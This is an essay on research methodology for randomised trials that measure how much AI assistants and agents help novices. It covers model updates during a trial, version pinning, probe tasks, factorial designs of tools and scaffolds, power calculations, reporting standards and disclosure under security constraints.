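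A model update during the study does the most damage when the trial compares two AI configurations. Suppose novices average 38 points with a chat assistant and 52 with an agent, a gap of 14 points. Halfway through recruitment, the provider updates the model behind the agent but not the one behind the chat assistant, and later participants in the agent arm score 6 points higher on average. The agent arm's overall average rises to 55, and the measured gap grows to 17. Three of those points come from the newer model, but the researchers would attribute them to the tools.

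When people join a trial over several months, they receive different versions of the model even if every update reaches all users on the same day. This does little harm as long as the team assigns people to both arms in the same proportion throughout. But if the AI arm fills up in March and the control arm in June, the comparison mixes the effect of AI with everything else that changed in between.

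### Freezing the model or letting it update

Freezing the model makes the treatment easier to define. If the result will inform a decision about releasing a particular model, participants need to use that model throughout. Freezing is even more important in a trial that compares tools, since an update can change how much a tool helps. Freezing also gives other researchers a specific treatment to replicate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends pinning model versions for these reasons.

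The main argument for allowing updates is that people outside the trial get them. Someone who spends eight weeks on a project will probably try a better model when it comes out, and a trial that withholds it may understate what that person could achieve. A frozen model also becomes outdated while researchers analyse their data. Active Site's last session was on 22 August 2025 and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, so even its newest model had been available for six months when the results appeared. Freezing can also create a safety problem if the provider finds a flaw during the trial and participants keep using the faulty version.

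Letting models update during a trial makes participants' experience more realistic, but it does not necessarily make the estimate more useful for prediction. Updates follow the vendors' release schedules, so a trial that started two months later would have had a different sequence of models. Future users will not face the exact sequence that Active Site's participants did.

Freezing the model seems the better default for trials that last a few days or compare configurations. Updates are easier to justify in a long trial about what people can do with whatever is on the market, if the team records each update and its date. A team that expects a major release can also make it part of the experiment by randomly choosing which participants in the AI arm get the new model first. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a similar opportunity in providers' phased releases. These can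 act as natural experiments when the order of access depends on something like server capacity and not on who the users are.

### Ways to hold the model still, and their limits

The obvious remedy is a dated snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall found that five of the nine companies they studied documented an identifier that customers could pin, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the system they were using was the one in the company's published evaluation. A snapshot also doesn't cover the whole configuration. As *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* puts it, "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because customers have no setting that fixes the software and hardware that serve the model.

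That study also shows how hard it is to restore old behaviour. In June, the Claude model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers requested maximum effort in August, the model produced about 80% as much reasoning as in June, but it now reasoned in every run. A trial team that tried to undo an update this way would give its later participants another new treatment.

Paskov and colleagues report that researchers want providers to guarantee that the version will stay fixed for the length of a study, and to supply identifiers for the whole system, not just the model. This would probably solve most of the problem, but companies would have to be willing to cooperate.

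Researchers have more control over open-weight models because they can download the weights and run them on their own computers, but they still have to save the exact version. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reported its serving software, numerical precision and sampling settings in detail but did not pin the revision of the open-weight model it downloaded. Researchers lose some of this control when they rent the same model from a hosting company. Abraham and Bucknall found that two hosts offered the same OpenAI open-weight model, but only one disclosed the precision it used. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents, so researchers can later check whether the deployment has changed.

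The larger limit of using an open model is that a developer deciding whether to release a closed one can't learn the closed model's uplift from the trial. Fixing the weights also doesn't stop the web pages that an agent reads from changing during the study.

Logging the version identifier of every reply taklittle effort, and a team that doesn't do it can't reconstruct the record later. Changes that the provider labels will show up in the log. In October 2026, for example, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after releasing the older model. The log won't show unlabelled changes. Facchini recorded the requested and returned model names for every call in September and October 2026, and they matched every time, including for the Claude model whose behaviour changed.

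### Repeated probe tasks

A team can look for unlabelled changes by sending the model a fixed set of requests throughout the trial. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, gives a simple measure of change between versions t and t+1:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)].

Here x is a request from the fixed set, and g is the type of outcome it produces, such as an answer or a refusal. D is the share of requests for which the outcome type changes.

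Models vary from run to run, so D will seldom be zero even without an update. In the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the same version gave different results on 2.8% of repeated requests in one case and 7.0% in another. A trial team should therefore measure this background rate before the first participant arrives. If the rate is 5% and the team uses 200 requests, about 10 outcomes will differ by chance. If 22 differ, something has almost certainly changed, because chance alone would produce that many less than once in a thousand checks. A real rise to 7% could easily go unnoticed, because it would produce about 14 differences, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in eight. A team that ran the check at each of 39 sessions and investigated every result with P < 0.05 could expect about two false alarms.

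As *RADE* notes, D misses any change in the content of an answer whose type stays the same. A model that began recommending the wrong DNA fragments would still be counted as "answering", so the team also needs to score correctness. The choice of requests matters as much as their number, because changes can be concentrated in a few items. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeated the same items daily and found that a minority drifted much more than the rest. Answers from consecutive days differed more than answers from two runs on the same day, but the order of the items also changed between days, which may explain some of the difference. A trial team should keep the order fixed.

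For an agent, some of the requests need to be whole tasks with the tools switched on, because questions in a plain chat could miss a broken tool or refusals that only tool use triggers. The team should send the requests through the same interface and type of account that participants use. The companies' terms may also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms, or have clauses against competing products that could be read as restricting it.

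Probes can show when a model changed, but to measure the effect on participants, the team has to analyse the trial's results by date. This is fairly simple when people join over several months, because the team can compare the AI and control arms separately for people who took part before and after the change. Both comparisons are fair if assignment was random throughout, although each has fewer people and a wider margin of error. The difference between the two estimates may reflect the update, but also anything else that changed, such as the kind of person who signed up late.

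In a trial where everyone starts together, the cleanest option is usually a cut-off before the change, such as session 27 in the Active Site trial. This works best if the team chooses the cut-off in advance, because a team that has seen the results could choose the one that gives the most striking answer.

### When the model no longer exists

Researchers who freeze a model version for a trial can still lose access to it. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By June 2026, Google had shut down one, Mistral had retired another, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service used for the test. The notice periods for such changes in the companies' documents ranged from zero to six months, and in the two cases that could be checked, the promised notice did not arrive. If a trial takes more than a year from planning to results, as Active Site's did, its model could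 become unavailable before the trial is finished.

Other researchers can still reanalyse the data from such a trial and, if the team kept the conversations, check what advice the participants received. But they can't give new participants the same treatment. If a second trial uses the successor model and gets a different result, the first result may have been a fluke or the models may differ, and researchers can't tell which from the two trials alone. A trial without safety filters is even harder to repeat, because the provider would have to offer the old model and agree to switch off its filters again.

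A retired model is sometimes still available elsewhere. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it until September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. This could give a research team a few more months with the model, although hosts can add their own filters. DeepSeek-V3.1 is an open-weight model, so anyone who saved a copy can still run it.

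When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the team can at least run participants' questions on both the old model and its successor while both are available. Facchini did this for only one of four pairs, the OpenAI models, which ran on the same day. The other three comparisons mix the change of model with a year of other changes. Such a comparison, like the later test of newer models on the Active Site conversations, could show whether the successor makes the same mistakes, but not how well people would do with it.

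Researchers could not repeat a study exactly even with a perfectly preserved model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noted that the same group of people would perform differently six months later because they would be more familiar with language models. A team that reran the Active Site trial with the original 2025 models would recruit biology novices who had probably used AI for longer than the first participants had.

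## Designing and reporting a study that varies the configuration

Trials differ in their participants and dates as well as their tools, so comparing configurations across trials doesn't isolate the effect of a tool or scaffold. To measure that effect, a team has to vary the tool or scaffold by random assignment within one trial and keep the model fixed at one snapshot. The simplest design that varies both tool access and scaffold is a two-by-two factorial trial.

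### Four AI arms and a control

Suppose novices write the pond report with an agent. For each novice, one coin flip determines whether the agent may run code and browse the web (tools on) or not (tools off), and another determines whether it runs in scaffold A or scaffold B. This makes four AI arms. Novices in a fifth arm have only the internet, and their average score, invented for this example, is 30.

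| Average score (invented figures) | Tools off | Tools on | Gain from tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 38 | 44 | 6 |
| Scaffold B | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Gain from switching to B | 2 | 14 | |

Write m(A, on) for the average score with scaffold A and tools on, and so on. Each main effect is the average of two differences between cells, and the interaction is the difference between two differences:

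Tool effect = ½{[m(A, on) − m(A, off)] + [m(B, on) − m(B, off)]} = ½(6 + 18) = 12

Scaffold effect = ½{[m(B, off) − m(A, off)] + [m(B, on) − m(A, on)]} = ½(2 + 14) = 8

Interaction = [m(B, on) − m(B, off)] − [m(A, on) − m(A, off)] = 18 − 6 = 12

Without the interaction, scaffold B with tools would score only 38 + 6 + 2 = 46.

The three formulas omit the control arm, but the team needs it to calculate uplift, which is 8 points without tools and 14 with them in scaffold A, and 10 and 28 in scaffold B. The tool effect of 12 points needs careful interpretation when the interaction is this large, because it is the average of a 6-point gain in scaffold A and an 18-point gain in scaffold B.

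The team has to decide what turning a tool off means. If the team blocks code execution but leaves the instructions for using it in the system prompt, the agent may waste steps on rejected calls. If the team also removes the instructions, the treatment includes a change to the prompt. Either choice is defensible as long as the team makes the same one in both scaffolds and reports it.

### What the interaction costs

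Let n be the number of people in each AI arm and σ the standard deviation of individual scores. The variance of each arm's average score is σ²/n. A main effect is the sum of two of the four averages minus the sum of the other two, divided by two, so its variance is ¼ × 4σ²/n and its standard error is σ/√n. The interaction also adds two averages and subtracts the other two, but it isn't divided by two, so its variance is 4σ²/n and its standard error is 2σ/√n, twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction the same size as a main effect needs four times the sample. Some textbooks define the interaction as half this difference, but that halves both the effect and its standard error, so the required sample doesn't change.

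With a standard deviation of 20 points and 80% power, the example needs these numbers:

| Effect to detect | People in the four AI arms, 5% significance level | Same, 0.5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Tool effect of 12 points | 88 | 148 |
| Interaction of 12 points | 352 | 592 |
| Interaction of 6 points | 1,396 | 2,368 |

The last column uses a threshold of P < 0.005. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this threshold for novel claims about the effects of AI because early false positives set bad precedents. It also gives the fourfold rule for interactions, and advises teams without good prior evidence to plan for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. The tool effect in the example is 0.6 standard deviations. If it were 0.4, detecting an interaction as large as the main effect at the stricter threshold would require more than 1,300 people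 in the AI arms alone. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants.

The fourfold rule can be too pessimistic. If tools added nothing in scaffold A and 24 points in scaffold B, the main effect would still be 12 points, but the interaction would be 24, and 88 people would be enough to detect either. An interaction is therefore much easier to detect when tools help in only one scaffold than when they help in both but somewhat more in one.

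Varying the scaffold as well as tool access doesn't make the estimate of the tool effect less precise, so the factorial design is attractive even to a team that lacks the resources to study the interaction between the two.

The comparison with the control arm is less precise. When four arms share one control arm, the design is most efficient when the control arm is about twice as large as each of the others, which here means 44 people in the control arm and 22 in each of the other four. Such a trial would have about a one-in-three chance of detecting the 8-point uplift of scaffold A without tools.

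### Splitting Active Site's AI arm

Readers would have learned very little about the trial's main outcome if Active Site had given half of the 77 people in its AI arm an agent with code execution.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial around pilot simulations that turned out far too optimistic about two of the three core tasks.

| Success rate | Internet arm, planned | Internet arm, observed | AI arm, planned | AI arm, observed |
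|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

At the planned rates, about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power. At the internet arm's observed rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have missed an effect of that size almost two times out of three. These figures are for a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is much easier to pass than the 0.005 threshold.

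Only four people in the AI arm completed all three tasks. If the team had split the arm into groups of 38 and 39, even four successes against none would not have been significant (P is about 0.06 one-sided and 0.12 two-sided). Better tools might have produced more successes, but if two of the 38 people without them had succeeded, eight of the 39 with them would have had to succeed to reach even one-sided significance, roughly a fourfold difference. More people succeeded at growing cells, so that task would have given more information, but the split would have reliably detected only gaps of about 30 percentage points or more, such as 54% against 84%.

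The trial's size was only part of the problem, because changing the tools can't show much when almost everyone fails a task for reasons unrelated to the tools. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots to estimate success rates, or longer trials. A pilot is especially useful to a team that plans to vary tools, because it can also show whether people fail at a step that a tool could perform.

### Screening configurations with agents alone

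The cheapest way to narrow the choice of configurations is to run agents without people. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, recommend at least a two-by-two grid of models and scaffolds, with the tasks, their order, the software environment, the scoring and the stopping rules held constant. Their grid of three models and three scaffolds took 1,800 attempts at software problems, at about 12 cents each. The total was $216, compared with $1.9 million for the Active Site trial.

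A team could replace one side of the grid with tool permissions and run every candidate configuration on the tasks it plans to give participants. Before recruiting anyone, the team would learn which configurations crash, refuse or run out of budget, and which ones a spending cap would constrain. With GPT-5.4, the most elaborate scaffold built by Zhang, Xu and colleagues cost a third less than the minimal one, while with GLM-5.1 it cost 70% more. The same dollar cap could therefore favour a different scaffold for each model.

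Configurations may rank differently when agents run alone than when people work with them, since participants fix some failed runs and ruin some good ones. A team that keeps only the top performer could discard the configuration that would have helped novices most. Screening with agents alone is safer for removing broken configurations, or for choosing two that differ a lot on the relevant step, than for picking the best one. The team can make screening more realistic by using requests that novices wrote in a pilot, because a researcher's well-specified prompts don't show which scaffolds can handle vague requests.

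### Using each participant twice, and counting steps

In a crossover trial, each participant works with more than one configuration, on different tasks and in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in skill. If a person's two scores have correlation ρ, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms, or a quarter as many when ρ is 0.5. The team could assign each person to one scaffold and have them do one task with tools and another without. At that correlation, detecting the 12-point interaction would take 88 people instead of 352.

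In a crossover design, participants can't unlearn what they learned while using the first configuration. A novice who watches an agent repair inconsistent dates may check the dates in the next task without being told, and so do better with tools off than someone who started with them off. Random order balances ordinary practice, but it doesn't remove this carryover, which makes the tools look less useful than they are. The team can check for it by analysing the first task alone, but this loses most of the extra precision that crossover provides. Crossover seems reasonable for tasks of an hour or two, but unworkable for an eight-week laboratory course.

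Recording how far each participant got is another way to learn more from a small sample. Hong and colleagues divided four of their tasks into steps and modelled the furthest step each participant reached. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI access helped people get further, although they detected no effect on the main outcome.

Step outcomes suit tool experiments particularly well because a tool usually acts on one step. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 29 of the 77 people (38%) in Active Site's AI arm had a workable plan for the cloning task. If half of that arm had received code execution, the trial would have had about 80% power to detect a rise in this share from 38% to 68%. That effect is large but not absurd, since a short program might be able to check every option for the choice involved. The same split would have been nearly useless for studying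 the main outcome.

However, a gain at an early step may not carry through to completion. In Active Site's cloning task, the AI arm was ahead at every tracked step except completion. Steps also differ in difficulty, so "two steps further" can mean different amounts of progress, and a team that defines the steps after seeing the data can choose ones that favor its hypothesis. Before the trial starts, the team should name the step that each tool is expected to affect.

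### Designs for models that keep changing

A team that can't decide whether to freeze the model can run two AI arms and randomly assign participants to either a frozen snapshot or the provider's current version. The difference in outcomes between the two arms estimates the effect of the updates.

But the provider decides when updates come, and if none come during the trial, the team gets no benefit from splitting its AI arm. A late update helps little more. Suppose a new model would add 10 points for anyone still working, but 70% of participants have finished when it arrives. The arms would then differ by 3 points on average, and detecting that difference with a standard deviation of 20 would take about 700 people in each arm. The design makes most sense when the team knows that a major release is coming early in the trial.

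The alternative is to keep the task fixed and recruit a new cohort for each new configuration, much as METR's fixed-task pilot did with two models at one time. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed standardised libraries of tasks that many studies could share. Successive cohorts will differ in their experience with AI, so each one needs an arm that uses an earlier configuration as a bridge. If every cohort compares only the newest configuration with the one before, the errors build up. Three comparisons with standard errors of 3 points each give a total change with a standard error of 5.2 points. Using the first configuration in every cohort avoids this, but only while that configuration is still available, so an open-weight model is the safest choice for the bridge.

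A fixed task also becomes less useful over time. Participants may talk about it, and a published solution may end up in the training data of later models. Once most people with an agent score near the maximum, a better agent can't raise the average much. The team can keep some versions of the task unpublished, although this makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the task was fair.

### What the reporting standards ask for

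Since 2020, medical researchers have had CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting completed trials of AI, and SPIRIT-AI, a checklist for trial protocols. As *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes them, CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials, such as the algorithm's version, the policy on updates and how people interacted with the system. SPIRIT-AI requires the protocol to set out the intended use, the input data, the interface and a plan for handling updates. Both are written for fairly static medical products, which a single version number identifies much better than it identifies an agent.

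*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the closest standard in subject matter. A benchmark report must identify the model version, active safeguards and tools, and describe the scaffold and the limits on time or tokens. It must also give results under different conditions, such as different tool access, or state that no other conditions were tested. *STREAM* acknowledges that its first version does not fully cover uplift studies, but an appendix provisionally recommends reporting participants' AI training and experience, which models they had, whether safeguards were on, and whether they had additional scaffolding or tools.

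The standard requires a team to report only whether participants had additional tools, so a team could comply by writing "participants had additional tools." Oddly, a developer that follows the standard therefore has to describe an agent more fully when it works alone than when a person uses it.

The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines* cover uplift trials and add much that the other standards lack. They call for monitoring whether participants use the AI they were assigned, sharing the AI prompts and other study materials, and testing whether changes in the AI system during the study affect the results. Their template for claims includes the population, the AI condition, the effect with its confidence interval, the comparison and the period.

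The guidelines have a large gap for agents, though, because none of the 33 explicitly requires the scaffold version, the tool list, the permissions, the safety filters or the budget. The paper criticises earlier standards for giving no guidance on documenting an AI system's degree of autonomy, but none of its own guidelines requires it either. A generous reader could find some of these items under "study materials" or "technical infrastructure", and a careful team would report them anyway. But a checklist is mostly useful for what people forget, and a team could follow all 33 guidelines without telling readers whether its agent could run code.

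Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for agent benchmarks, which fills much of the gap. Its fields include the tool list, file and network access, rules for retrying and stopping, limits on steps and time, and when a human must approve an action.

| Part of the configuration | *STREAM*, benchmarks | *STREAM*, uplift studies | 33 guidelines | Harness Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact version | Which models | In sample wording | Not covered |
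| Scaffold | Description | Whether any was added | Not required | Detailed description |
| Tool list | Required | Whether any were added | Not required | Required |
| Permissions | Outline of the environment | Not covered | Not required | Required |
| Safety filters | Required | Whether they were on | Not required | Not covered |
| Budget | Required | Not covered | Not required | Steps, time and context |
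| Changes during the study | Not covered | Not covered | Sensitivity analysis | Not covered |

No column is enough for a trial of people with agents, but a team could combine them in a single paragraph.

### A model disclosure paragraph

The paragraph below is for an imaginary trial with the two-by-two design and the numbers used above. Every detail is invented.

> The 88 participants in the four AI arms used Model M (snapshot 2026-09-14, medium reasoning setting) between 5 and 16 October 2026. Scaffold A was Agent X, version 3.2.1, and scaffold B was Agent Y, version 0.9.4, both with automatic updates switched off. The supplement contains their system prompts and tool descriptions. In all four arms, the agent could read the pond data and write to one project folder. With tools on, it could also run Python and shell commands in a sandbox, search the web and open public pages, all without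 asking for approval. It could not sign in to accounts, send messages or submit forms. With tools off, the sandbox blocked code, shell commands and web access, and the system prompt did not mention them. The provider's standard safety filters blocked 14 of 9,212 requests. Each participant had four hours and 3 million tokens, and three people reached the token limit. Participants saw a live list of the agent's actions and could stop it at any time. The 44 people in the control arm had the same laptops, training and internet access, with AI answers in search results blocked. All participants could use a web browser. The returned model name never changed, and daily probe tasks showed no change beyond the rate measured before the trial. Web search failed for 50 minutes on 9 October, which affected six participants, who remain in the analysis.

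The counts are as important as the settings. To judge how much the limit of 3 million tokens mattered, readers need to know that three people reached it. They also need to know whether the "standard safety filters" blocked 14 requests or 4,000. The paragraph also separates what the agent could do from what participants could do in their own browsers.

### Security and commercial secrecy

Some teams can't publish a paragraph like this in full. Paskov and colleagues say that published uplift studies often leave out key details of their methods for safety reasons, and that many teams work under security restrictions or commercial confidentiality.

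The security concern is stronger for a factorial trial than for a trial of one configuration. A finding that novices failed until their agent had a particular database in a particular scaffold is close to a set of instructions, while a finding that "AI helped novices" is of little use to a misuser. In a dangerous domain, the interaction effect may be the most sensitive result.

That is a reason to withhold particular details, but most of the paragraph is harmless. A misuser would probably not benefit from knowing the date of a snapshot, the length of a session or the number of people who ran out of tokens. Active Site's trial concerned steps towards making a virus. Hong and colleagues still named the models and the blocked websites and published the analysis code, after an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security had assessed the risks of publication. For details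 that are too sensitive to publish, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. For example, researchers could write "one specialised biological database" in the report and have the institute confirm which one it was.

Commercial secrecy is harder to justify when a developer uses the trial to argue that its model is safe. The developer may have a legitimate interest in hiding an unreleased scaffold from competitors, but secrecy could also hide a weak one. Confidential review is a reasonable compromise, but readers have to trust the reviewer's competence and independence, and other researchers can't replicate a configuration they haven't seen.

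A team can reduce the need for trust by publishing a digital fingerprint of the complete configuration file before the trial begins. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and any edit to the file would change it. It reveals nothing practical about the scaffold or the tools. If the team later releases the file or shows it to a regulator, anyone with the file can check that it hasn't changed since before the trial.
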